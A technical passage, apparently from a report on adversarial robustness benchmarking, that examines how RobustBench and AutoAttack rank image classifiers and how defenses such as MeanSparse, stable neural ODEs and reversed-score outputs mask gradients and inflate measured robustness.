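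The best known robust accuracy is below AutoAttack's figure for 16 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models. For 11 of them the difference is at most 0.13 points, and the lower figure comes from the model's own paper, which reports results for AutoAttack combined with one more attack. The other five differences range from 0.37 to 11.10 points. The remaining 82 models have no lower result on record, possibly because nobody has tried other attacks on them.

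### Budgets, test images and random variation

Each leaderboard has a fixed perturbation budget. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted the entries shown for 2026, and the 2021 counts come from Croce and colleagues, who may have included undefended baseline models:

| Leaderboard | ε | Test images | Entries in 2021 | Entries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 63 | 98 |
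| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 5,000 | 6 | 30 |

Seven of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries under L∞ use ε = 0.031, about 1% smaller than the usual 8/255. RobustBench also ranks models by their accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar corruptions, but those tests involve no attacker and don't use AutoAttack.

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, too many for such a slow evaluation, so Croce and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 and use the same ones for every model. Each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. The top two ImageNet models on the project page have robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. They differ by six images, too few to tell which would be ahead on all 50,000.

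AutoAttack uses random starting points, and Square Attack also chooses its squares at random. To measure the effect, Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four random seeds each, using a single Tesla V100 graphics processor:

| Model | Leaderboard | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
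| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
| Wu and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, L∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, L∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

The largest standard deviation, 0.018 points, is about two images out of 10,000. Evaluations take longer on more robust models because more images go through all four attacks. The first two models have the same architecture, but about 25% more images survive the attacks on the second, and its evaluation took 28% longer.

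Library versions made a bigger difference than the random seed on ImageNet. Using different versions of two Python libraries changed a model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 percentage points, probably because the versions resized the images slightly differently. Croce and colleagues then required specific versions, although the current code also accepts newer ones.

Repeated runs can agree and still overstate robust accuracy, since they may all miss the same adversarial examples. For one of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, a mathematical proof guarantees robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it overstated this model's robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points. The other entries list no such lower bound.

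### Three kinds of excluded model

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model because standard attacks can fail on them even when they aren't robust.

**Models whose gradients are zero.** A model that rounds its input, for example, has zero gradients. BPDA can often get around the rounding, but the evaluator has to choose a suitable substitute for each defense, which is hard to standardize. Gradient-free attacks still work, though usually less well than gradient-based attacks do on ordinary models. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitively robust defense based solely on zero gradients.

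Suppose someone added a rounding step to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 57% robust accuracy. The gradient-based attacks would stop working. Only Square Attack would remain, and it typically leaves such networks with 7 to 10 points more accuracy. The measured robust accuracy could rise to about 65%, which would move the model from around 50th place to 15th, even if the rounding had made it no more robust.

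A model with random components can give the same image different labels on different runs, so evaluators first have to decide what counts as a correct classification. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, and averaging them with expectation over transformation (EOT) isn't always enough.

**Some models run an optimization loop to classify an image.** Defense-GAN, for example, searches a generative model's possible outputs for the image most like the input, and classifies that image instead. Computing gradients through the whole search is difficult or takes a lot of computation, and successful attacks on such defenses usually need hand-designed losses.

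These rules don't exclude every model with misleading gradients. The first rule requires generally nonzero gradients, which k-WTA has. The overconfident model of Atzmon and colleagues is also on the leaderboard because, although its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the gradients of its scores don't.

The rules also exclude some defenses that do work. Adding random noise to an image many times and taking the most common prediction can give a provable guarantee of robustness, but it breaks the rule against randomness.

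Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded defenses. They argue that no standard test has proved reliable across such defenses, so each would need its own time-consuming adaptive attack. They prefer reliable results to an unrestricted leaderboard that might greatly overstate robustness, and they promise to relax the rules if a good standard test becomes available.

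### Square Attack as an alarm

A gradient-free attack should matter most when a model's gradients are useless, but RobustBench excludes the clearest examples of such models. This weakens the case for using Square Attack to lower leaderboard scores. On the remaining models, it may be more useful for indicating that a result is unreliable than for finding additional adversarial examples.

This argument is strongest for models with zero gradients, where Square Attack could be the only one of the four attacks that works. It is weaker for randomized models, since Square Attack did much worse than APGD-CE on those Croce and Hein tested. It is also weaker for models with optimization loops. Square Attack doesn't need to differentiate through the loop, but it has to run the whole loop for every query. With 100 steps per loop, its 5,000 queries would take 500,000 steps for each image that survives.

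RobustBench marks an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other three attacks. It records that 65 of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries do not meet this condition, so Square Attack presumably fooled each of those models on at most 20 additional images.

Even a contribution below 0.2 points from Square Attack could affect the ranking, because 21 of the 49 gaps between neighboring models in the CIFAR-10 top 50 are smaller than that. But Square Attack added almost nothing on the adversarially trained models that Melis and colleagues tested, so it probably changes the rank of few models.

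In tests by Melis and colleagues, Square Attack, which RobustBench uses as a warning, took between 43% and 50% of AutoAttack's running time on the three adversarially trained models.

### How the warning works

AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, so it can calculate the drop from two figures it already has:

$$D = A_{\text{white-box}} - A_{\text{Square}}$$

The first term is the accuracy left after APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T, and the second is the accuracy left after Square Attack has also run. AutoAttack prints a warning if D is greater than 0.2 percentage points, which means a drop of at least 21 images out of 10,000, or at least 11 out of the 5,000 ImageNet images.

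Croce and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.2 points. The drop for the k-WTA DenseNet, which prompted the warning, was at least 50 times as large. They recommend following up a warning with an adaptive attack.

Testing fewer images would take less computation but make the warning less reliable. On a random sample of 1,000 images, the warning appears if Square Attack fools the model on at least three that the other attacks missed. k-WTA would easily trigger it, since Melis and colleagues found about 100 such images. If the drop on the full test set were 0.4 points, twice the threshold, a sample would contain four such images on average, but about 24% of samples would contain two or fewer and produce no warning.

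RobustBench lists the warning's result as "Unknown" for 31 of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, probably because most of them went through AutoAttack before the warning existed. One of the 31 is the model by Kim and Wang, whose accuracy was 1.71 points lower under the full ensemble than under APGD-T alone. If Square Attack caused all of that difference, the drop was more than eight times the warning's threshold, but FAB-T or APGD-CE may have caused some of it.

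### Missed problems and false alarms

The warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient-based attacks fail. If a defense causes both to miss adversarial examples, the warning doesn't appear. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 10%, but the gradient-based attacks lower its measured accuracy only to 70% and Square Attack lowers it no further. AutoAttack then reports 70% without a warning.

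RobustBench flags the results of only two of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries as potentially unreliable: the k-WTA DenseNet and a network with a neural ODE block, a component that solves a differential equation. RobustBench doesn't give the reason for the second flag. Both are among the five models whose best known robust accuracy is more than 0.3 points below AutoAttack's figure. The other three are not flagged, so only two of the five largest known overestimates on this leaderboard have a warning. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the warning fails, especially since researchers may have chosen to attack models that already looked suspicious.

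A gradient-based attack can also fail without triggering the warning. On the second defense by Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE did far worse than Square Attack, but APGD-T reduced accuracy to 0% before Square Attack's turn, so Square Attack could not lower it further. No warning was needed, because AutoAttack's final result was correct.

A warning can also appear for a model that is still largely robust, as often happens on MNIST. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack could account for a drop of up to 2.07 points, and the actual drop was probably large enough to trigger the warning. Yet AutoAttack's result was only half a point above the lowest known figure. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so these false alarms mostly affect people who run AutoAttack themselves.

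After a warning, evaluators can run Square Attack again with more queries and restarts. If accuracy hardly changes, as on the robust MNIST networks, the first result was probably close to the lowest accuracy Square Attack can reach. If it falls sharply, as on k-WTA, evaluators need an adaptive attack. A stable accuracy could still be too high if Square Attack is stuck.

### AutoAttack's other checks

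AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks to the code in September 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms. Besides the Square Attack warning, the project's documentation describes four:

| Check | When AutoAttack prints a warning |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Repeated runs on the same images give different scores or a different accuracy |
| Zero gradients | The gradient of the DLR loss is zero for at least one image at APGD's starting point |
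| Optimization loop | The model computes gradients while classifying an image |
| Probabilities as output | The model appears to return probabilities instead of raw scores |

The first three correspond to RobustBench's exclusions. The fourth catches a common mistake in preparing a model for evaluation, which is converting its scores to probabilities. This can round away the differences that both the DLR loss and Square Attack need, and evaluators can fix it by removing the conversion.

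The zero-gradient check detects only gradients that are exactly zero, so it would not identify k-WTA's gradients as misleading. The check also uses the DLR loss, so a model whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero can pass it.

These checks print messages but don't stop the evaluation, so someone who reads only the final accuracy can miss them. For randomized models, the message recommends the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients. That version omits Square Attack, so the Square Attack warning doesn't appear.

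### Maintenance and use in 2026

RobustBench began as a successor to the results tables that Croce and Hein kept alongside AutoAttack's code. In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers announced that they had stopped updating their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables and referred readers to RobustBench.

By 2026, RobustBench was also changing little. In April, the newest papers on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L∞ norm and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard were from 2024. In July, Bunzel counted the same 98 and 38 models. According to a software directory's February 2026 copy of the code repository by Croce and colleagues, the latest change had been 11 months earlier. AutoAttack's code had last changed on May 16, 2024, and had 22 open issues when Ecosyste.ms checked it in September 2025.

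None of this shows whether researchers stopped submitting models or the maintainers stopped adding them. Hosting costs are unlikely to be the reason. In 2021, all the downloadable models fit into a $2-a-month storage plan, and the maintainers ran evaluations on their research groups' servers. But somebody still has to check each submission and run an evaluation that can take most of a day.

Researchers continued to use RobustBench. The software directory recorded 2,086 downloads of its Python package in one month. Bunzel used all 186 models from the four leaderboards to measure how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose when they are made robust. The CIFAR-10 L∞ models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on these images than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

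Bunzel used the AutoAttack results instead of the best known figures, which puts a different model in first place. *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10 under L∞, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, with a best known robust accuracy of 73.10%, behind a model with 73.71%.

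## Leaderboard models that stronger attacks brought down

Stronger attacks have pushed robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's result on five of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under L∞. One is the k-WTA DenseNet, near the bottom of the leaderboard. The other four are much higher up, and each adds something to a network that was already robust. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) adds a differential equation. Two of the four models use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which inserts an operation that erases small variations inside the network. MixedNUTS (2024) combines a robust network with a second one.

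The table gives RobustBench's figures as of April 2026 and adds the rank each model would have if only AutoAttack counted:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Gap | Rank by AutoAttack | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | 3 | 7 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | 5 | 16 |
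| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 | 8 | 6 |
| k-WTA DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | 94 | 94 |

The neural ODE drops the most places, from fifth to 16th. MixedNUTS ranks higher after the corrections, even though its accuracy fell, because two of the models above it lost more accuracy.

### The stable neural ODE

A neural ODE block takes the features that a network has computed for an image, treats them as the starting point z(0) of a differential equation, and passes on the point z(T) that the equation reaches after time T:

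$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

Kang and colleagues trained f so that the features of each class start near a stable equilibrium, a point that nearby points return to. If an attacker nudges the features, the equation should pull them back before the last layer computes the scores.

A version with a single feature and an equilibrium at z\* shows why this also interferes with attacks:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(z - z^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad z(T) - z^* = e^{-T}\,(z(0) - z^*)$$

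With T = 5, the block shrinks any change to the feature to about 0.7% of its original size. But the derivative of z(T) with respect to z(0) is also e⁻ᵀ, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor. The real block has many features and can have several equilibria. If a change carries the features past the boundary between two equilibria, they end at the wrong one, yet the gradient may stay tiny until they reach that boundary.

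PGD under the L∞ norm could use such a small gradient in exact arithmetic, but software solves the equation only approximately, and its errors can be larger than the gradient. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, studied a related design and blamed solvers that adapt their step size. With such solvers, PGD failed but SPSA, which doesn't use the model's gradients, still worked.

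Kang and colleagues got similar results with several solvers, including some with a fixed step size, so adaptive steps may not be the whole explanation. But they compared the solvers using an attack that takes only one gradient step, which is too weak to settle the question.

Their own AutoAttack results look much more like masking than robustness. In Kang and colleagues' supplement, they attached the block to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy and varied T, using an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left:

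| Attack | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 8 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 3.52% | 8.59% | 73.05% | 92.41% | 92.67% |
| APGD-T | 8.20% | 9.49% | 71.06% | 92.19% | 91.80% |
| FAB-T | 26.95% | 95.05% | 94.92% | 95.10% | 95.02% |
| Square Attack | 73.95% | 80.30% | 81.30% | 80.86% | 85.55% |
| All four attacks | 0.10% | 3.34% | 24.22% | 80.16% | 82.81% |

From T = 5 to T = 8, accuracy rose by more than 80 points under the two APGD attacks but by about half a point under Square Attack. If the network had really become that much more robust, its accuracy under Square Attack should have risen much more. More likely, the gradients stopped guiding the APGD attacks effectively. Taken at face value, the 82.81% in the last column would put this network close to the best adversarially trained model in that norm, which had 84.97% before Amini and colleagues modified it.

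Square Attack's rank changed in the same way under the L∞ norm when Kang and colleagues attached the block to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. Without the block, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks, leaving 59.12% accuracy while APGD-T left 53.70%. With the block, it was the strongest, leaving 62.21% while APGD-T left 64.15% and FAB-T left 82.92%. The full ensemble left 53.69% without the block and 57.76% with it, which Kang and colleagues counted as a gain in robustness.

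The researchers also ran transfer tests. On CIFAR-10, PGD run directly on the defended network left 55.59% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 without the block left only 34%. A transferred attack shouldn't beat a direct one, and the researchers named gradient masking as a possible reason this one did.

The supplement reports the same test with a linear equation in the block. The direct attack left 29.2% accuracy and the transferred ones left 43.9% and 51.3%, from which the supplement concludes that the block didn't mask gradients from PGD. But the linear equation is a poor substitute for the full design because it has only one equilibrium, so the features can't cross from one to another.

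RobustBench's lower figure for the leaderboard model also comes from a transfer attack. The model builds on a WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The attack runs APGD on that base network, without the ODE block, and uses the resulting images against the full model. It succeeded on 708 test images that AutoAttack had counted as robust, which lowered robust accuracy from 71.28% under AutoAttack alone to 64.20% under both attacks.

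Transfer attacks are usually weak, but these two models presumably share most of their weights, so an image that moves the base network's features far enough will often move the ODE model's features too. The attacker gets usable gradients by leaving out the ODE component that spoils them.

The base model's best known robust accuracy is 66.56%, more than 2 points above the ODE model's. The block may therefore have reduced robustness, though this isn't certain because both figures are upper bounds. The apparent gain of almost 5 points under AutoAttack has disappeared, although AutoAttack did flag this result as potentially unreliable.

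### MeanSparse

MeanSparse works on a finished network. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to their average with the average itself:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel over the training images, and α sets the width of the band. Amini and colleagues reasoned that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can exploit small variations in them. Erasing these variations should therefore hinder the attacker more than it harms the model. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, erasing them lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.05 points.

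The operator is flat inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α = 0.25. The band then runs from 0.9 to 1.1. A value of 1.04 becomes 1.0, and raising it slightly leaves the output at 1.0. If a value of 1.15 would help fool the model, the gradient doesn't direct the attack toward it.

BPDA can fix this by passing the gradient through as if the operator weren't there. Several small steps can then raise the value from 1.04 to above 1.1, where the operator leaves it unchanged.

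The masking is only partial. If a channel's values were normally distributed, about 20% of them would fall inside the band at α = 0.25. The rest still pass useful gradients, so MeanSparse satisfies RobustBench's rule that models should generally have nonzero gradients, and APGD works on it, though less well than it should.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that their operator masks gradients. They added it after training because it would block the gradients that training needs. To show that the gains were real, they ran two further tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

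The first test used Square Attack, which left 57.37% accuracy on the original network and 60.30% on the version with α = 0.20. The gain was larger than under APGD, where accuracy rose from 49.12% to 50.37%. But Square Attack was already weak on the original network, where it missed adversarial examples for at least 8% of the test images, and the gain may only mean that it missed more after the change. The operator may well make the search harder, since it erases small changes to the features, including some that the search could otherwise have used to measure its progress.

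The second test was an adaptive attack. It added a penalty to PGD's loss:

$$\max_\delta \;\; \mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \lVert m_i \odot (z_i - z_i^{\delta}) \rVert$$

The vectors z and z^δ contain the values entering each MeanSparse operator before and after the attack, and the mask m selects the values that fall inside the band for the original image. The penalty discourages the attack from changing values that the operator would erase. With α = 0.20, accuracy was 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the strongest adaptive version, still above the original network's 51.56%.

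This attack leaves the values inside the band where they are and looks for changes elsewhere, whereas BPDA tries to push those values out. It also uses the operator's true gradient, which is zero for values inside the band. Its small improvement over PGD was therefore weak evidence that no adaptive attack could do better.

Running both versions of APGD with BPDA had a much larger effect on the leaderboard models. The table combines the CIFAR-10 results with those from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

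| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three models scored below the networks they were supposed to improve. The operator may not have made them less robust, because the base networks' scores are also upper bounds. But the records that Amini and colleagues reported on these two leaderboards now look like a product of masking. The BPDA results don't cover the ResNet-18, so the operator may still have given it a small real gain.

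The researchers probably made the problem worse by the way they chose α. They tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the highest robust accuracy without much loss on unaltered images. If widening the band hides more of the gradient, this procedure partly selects for values that hide it. RobustBench invites outside attacks partly because defenses may adapt too closely to AutoAttack.

RobustBench doesn't flag either CIFAR-10 MeanSparse model, so the Square Attack warning missed overstatements of 2.18 and 3.14 points. The warning appears only when Square Attack succeeds on images that APGD missed, and the ResNet-18 results suggest this was unlikely. With α = 0.20, APGD lowered accuracy about 10 points further than Square Attack did, even with part of its gradient missing. The warning can therefore miss masking that weakens gradient-based attacks but leaves them much stronger than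 Square Attack.

### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS combines a ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. Its developers attacked it with their own adaptive version of AutoAttack and reported the lower results. Robust accuracy fell from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10, a difference of 37 images out of 10,000, and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100, a difference of 11 images.

RobustBench doesn't explain what AutoAttack missed. The paper's title calls the mixing nonlinear, and a nonlinear step between the networks' scores and the final output could distort the losses that APGD maximizes.

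The correction hardly affects the case for MixedNUTS, which is designed mainly for accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS classifies 83.08% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 75.22% for the leading model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, also a WideResNet-70-16. The leading model's robust accuracy is less than 1 point higher.

### General-purpose attacks

The attacks on these four models exploited how each defense works. Other researchers have designed attacks that, like AutoAttack, run unchanged on any model. If these attacks lowered scores by several points across the leaderboard, the ranking would be in doubt.

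*Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) saves time by abandoning images that look hard to attack. Despite its name, it is not the attack that the MixedNUTS researchers ran. According to its abstract on the paper index Wizwand, it reduced robust accuracy further than existing methods in every case on nearly 50 models, using about a tenth as many iterations. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

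Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let an algorithm choose the attacks. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble A. It then repeatedly adds the attack a, with a number of steps t, that breaks the most additional images per step:

$$\max_{a,\,t} \; \frac{Q(A \oplus \langle a,t\rangle) - Q(A)}{t}$$

Q is the share of images that at least one attack in the ensemble breaks. Suppose one candidate would break 70 more images in 100 steps and another would break 30 more in 25 steps. AutoAE adds the second because it breaks 1.2 more images per step, compared with 0.7 for the first. It stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when the ensemble would exceed 1,000 steps.

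Liu and colleagues used AutoAE to build one attack ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one fairly weak robust model per norm. They ran the ensembles on 45 leading RobustBench models without further tuning, and in 29 cases found a lower robust accuracy than the best figure then known. The improvements were small. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models under L∞, AutoAE's figures were between 0.01 and 0.09 points below AutoAttack's.

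AutoAE's pool of candidates contained no gradient-free attack, so Square Attack wasn't needed to match or beat AutoAttack on nearly all of these models.

MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues (2024), fooled the leading CIFAR-100 model on one more image than AutoAttack did. It also gave the best known result on another WideResNet on that leaderboard, lowering the model's robust accuracy by 0.06 points, or six images.

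Pan, Wu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 105 models in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025). Their attack temporarily allows changes larger than ε, which can move the search past a local peak that would trap ordinary PGD.

With ε = 8/255, the attack starts with steps of 4/255. For the first ten steps, each pixel value may move up to 12/255 from the original. The limit then returns to 8/255, except at the 21st step, when the attack pulls every change back to within 4/255 as a kind of partial restart. After 30 steps, the step size halves and the cycle repeats with limits of 10/255, 8/255 and 6/255. At every step, the attack limits the changes in a copy of the image to the true budget of 8/255 and counts a success only if the model mislabels that copy.

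The attack left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 models. It needed about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. Much of that reduction comes from omitting Square Attack. On one WideResNet-28-10, Square Attack alone took 3,873 forward passes per image and left 74.05% accuracy, while the new attack took 104 and left 67.55%.

Pan and colleagues had found adversarial examples on that WideResNet for 18 images that AutoAttack had counted as robust. To check whether these additional successes were just luck, they reran AutoAttack on the images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs on the other eight. Over half of the additional successes were therefore on images that AutoAttack would almost never have broken, even with many reruns.

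The relaxed limits explain only part of the result. Without them, the attack left the three leading CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues tested with 0.12 to 0.27 points more accuracy, about the same as AutoAttack.

### Do the rankings survive?

Pan and colleagues list individual results for 30 CIFAR-10 models. The median difference from AutoAttack is about 0.1 points, and only four models lost more than 0.2:

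| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | Constraint relaxation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 68.06% | 67.35% | 0.71 |
| Geometry-aware training | 59.64% | 59.12% | 0.52 |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNest152 | 62.79% | 62.53% | 0.26 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 71.85% | 0.23 |

The model with the largest difference is another ensemble that mixes a robust network with a ResNet-152, so it isn't an ordinary adversarially trained model either.

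The second difference may be mostly an artifact of different perturbation budgets. RobustBench lists the geometry-aware model at ε = 0.031, while Pan and colleagues say they used 8/255, which is about 1% larger. On the ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues, accuracy under APGD fell by 5 points between 7/255 and 8/255. At that rate, the larger budget alone would lower accuracy by almost half a point.

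The corrections reverse the order of only two of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 models. Adaptive smoothing drops below a WideResNet-28-10, and two models that AutoAttack had separated by 0.03 points swap places. Many neighbors on the leaderboard are less than 0.2 points apart, but corrections of 0.1 points rarely reorder them because most of the models lose similar amounts. Among the 15 CIFAR-100 models that Pan and colleagues list, the only change is that adaptive smoothing again drops one place.

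A 0.03-point difference in rank was never very meaningful, since it amounts to three test images. For ordinary adversarially trained models, results from these attacks suggest that differences of half a point or more are reasonably stable, while differences of a tenth of a point are too small to read much into.

RobustBench's "best known" column omits some of these results. Of the 30 models, 21 had identical AutoAttack and best known figures when Pan and colleagues took them from the leaderboard. Their attack got below that figure on 20 of them. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 73.71% as the best known result for its leading CIFAR-10 model, although Pan and colleagues had lowered the model's robust accuracy to 73.59%. They lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's to 42.57%, while RobustBench lists 42.66% and credits it to MALT.

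The four general-purpose attacks share a limitation that MeanSparse exposes. AutoAE and the constraint relaxation attack rely entirely on gradients, so an operator that hides part of the gradient can weaken them as it weakens APGD. Constraint relaxation lowered the robust accuracy of the RaWideResNet with MeanSparse by only 0.23 points, to 71.85%, leaving it second among the 30 models. APGD with BPDA lowered it to 68.94%, which would put the model fifth.

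## Defenses that resist all four attacks without being robust

MeanSparse and the neural ODE made AutoAttack overstate robust accuracy by 2 to 7 points, mainly by weakening its gradient-based attacks. The overestimate can be much larger if a defense also disables Square Attack, which uses the model's scores to tell whether a change helped.

### Scores that never change

The simplest such defense is a final step that replaces the scores with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The margin is then 1 − 0 = 1 when the model classifies an image correctly and 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't, with no values in between.

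In the earlier example with a photograph of a cat, the first square lowered the margin from 1.2 to 0.6, so Square Attack kept it. With the new outputs, the margin would be 1 before and after, so the attack would discard the square and try the next one on the original stripes. It would never test two squares together in its 5,000 queries, so it could succeed only if the stripes fooled the model alone or with one square added.

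The gradient-based attacks would do no better, because outputs that stay at 1 and 0 have zero gradients. Someone could add this step to an undefended network and get high accuracy under AutoAttack without changing any predictions. The network's true robust accuracy would still be close to 0%.

RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, and AutoAttack's own checks should print a warning. An evaluator can also get around the defense by attacking the scores computed before the final step. An outsider who receives only labels can use a label-only attack, which starts from a different image that already gets a wrong label and moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, note that label-only attacks need thousands of queries to succeed often, compared with dozens for score-based attacks.

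### Noisy scores

The random noise defense, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds noise to every image before classifying it. Two queries with the same image then give slightly different margins, so Square Attack can't distinguish a square that lowers the margin from a chance drop caused by the noise.

Suppose the true margin is 1.2 and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 1,000 squares that have no real effect, the lowest reading will typically be about 0.88. A square that lowers the true margin to 1.15 then needs a reading below 0.88, which happens only about 0.3% of the time, so the attack will probably discard it.

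Chen and colleagues tested this defense on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After 2,500 Square Attack queries, the network's accuracy was 0.09% without the noise and 49.15% with it. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.78% to 91.05%.

RobustBench excludes the defense because it is randomized. AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which uses averaged gradients, would be a better test. The noise is small and the network was not trained to resist attacks, so the averaged gradient would probably still lead to adversarial examples.

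### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen and colleagues designed a defense that misleads score-based attacks without changing the predicted class. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses their order within each interval. If m is the true margin, the linear version of the defense aims to report

$$r(m) = 2\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - m$$

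With τ = 6, the paper's setting, a true margin m between 0 and 6 becomes 6 − m. If the true margin is 5, the model outputs a margin of 1. A square that lowers the true margin to 4 raises the output margin to 2, so Square Attack discards it. If a square instead raises the true margin to 5.5, the output margin falls to 0.5 and the attack keeps the square, even though the image is now further from being misclassified. The attack can then succeed only if a single square takes the true margin from 5.5 to below 0.

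The table gives the accuracy left by Square Attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Defense | No attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 78.30% | 67.44% |
| Reversed scores | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% |

With the reversed scores, the last 2,400 queries lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, as expected if the search was stuck. But the defense changes almost no predictions, so nearly every image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. Its true robust accuracy must therefore be close to 0%, even though its accuracy under Square Attack was 13 points higher than the adversarially trained network's.

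Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defense doesn't improve worst-case robustness and would raise accuracy under AutoAttack in an undesirable way. They intended it for online services, where attackers see only the scores and have reason to limit their queries, and it could be useful there. Besides misleading attackers, it corrects the model's confidence, which takes 100 optimization steps on the scores for every prediction. RobustBench's rule against optimization loops therefore excludes it.

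An attacker who suspects reversed scores can search for higher margins instead of lower ones. After 100 queries, this reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues responded with a second version, in which the reported margin follows a sine wave, rising in some places and falling in others. It kept at least 76% accuracy in the same tests.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, weakened both versions by switching direction whenever the search stalled. They then proposed a defense that makes either direction unreliable. Each interval still has length 6, but the reported margin alternates between two lines, 1.8 + 0.7m and 1.8 − 0.3m, every time the true margin changes by 0.12. Here are four true margins and what the linear and dashed line defenses report for them:

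| True margin | Linear defense | Dashed line defense |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1.90 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.10 | 4.53 |
| 3.5 | 2.50 | 0.75 |

Under the dashed line defense, lowering the true margin from 4.1 to 4.0 sharply lowers the reported margin, so the attack accepts the square. It then gets stuck, because every true margin between 0 and 4.0 has a reported margin above 0.60.

Fu and colleagues tested several versions of Square Attack on an ImageNet network, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. One version reversed direction when it stalled, and another sometimes accepted worse images in order to escape traps. They used 1,000 images that the undefended network classified correctly:

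| Defense | Standard attack | Reversing direction | Accepting worse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
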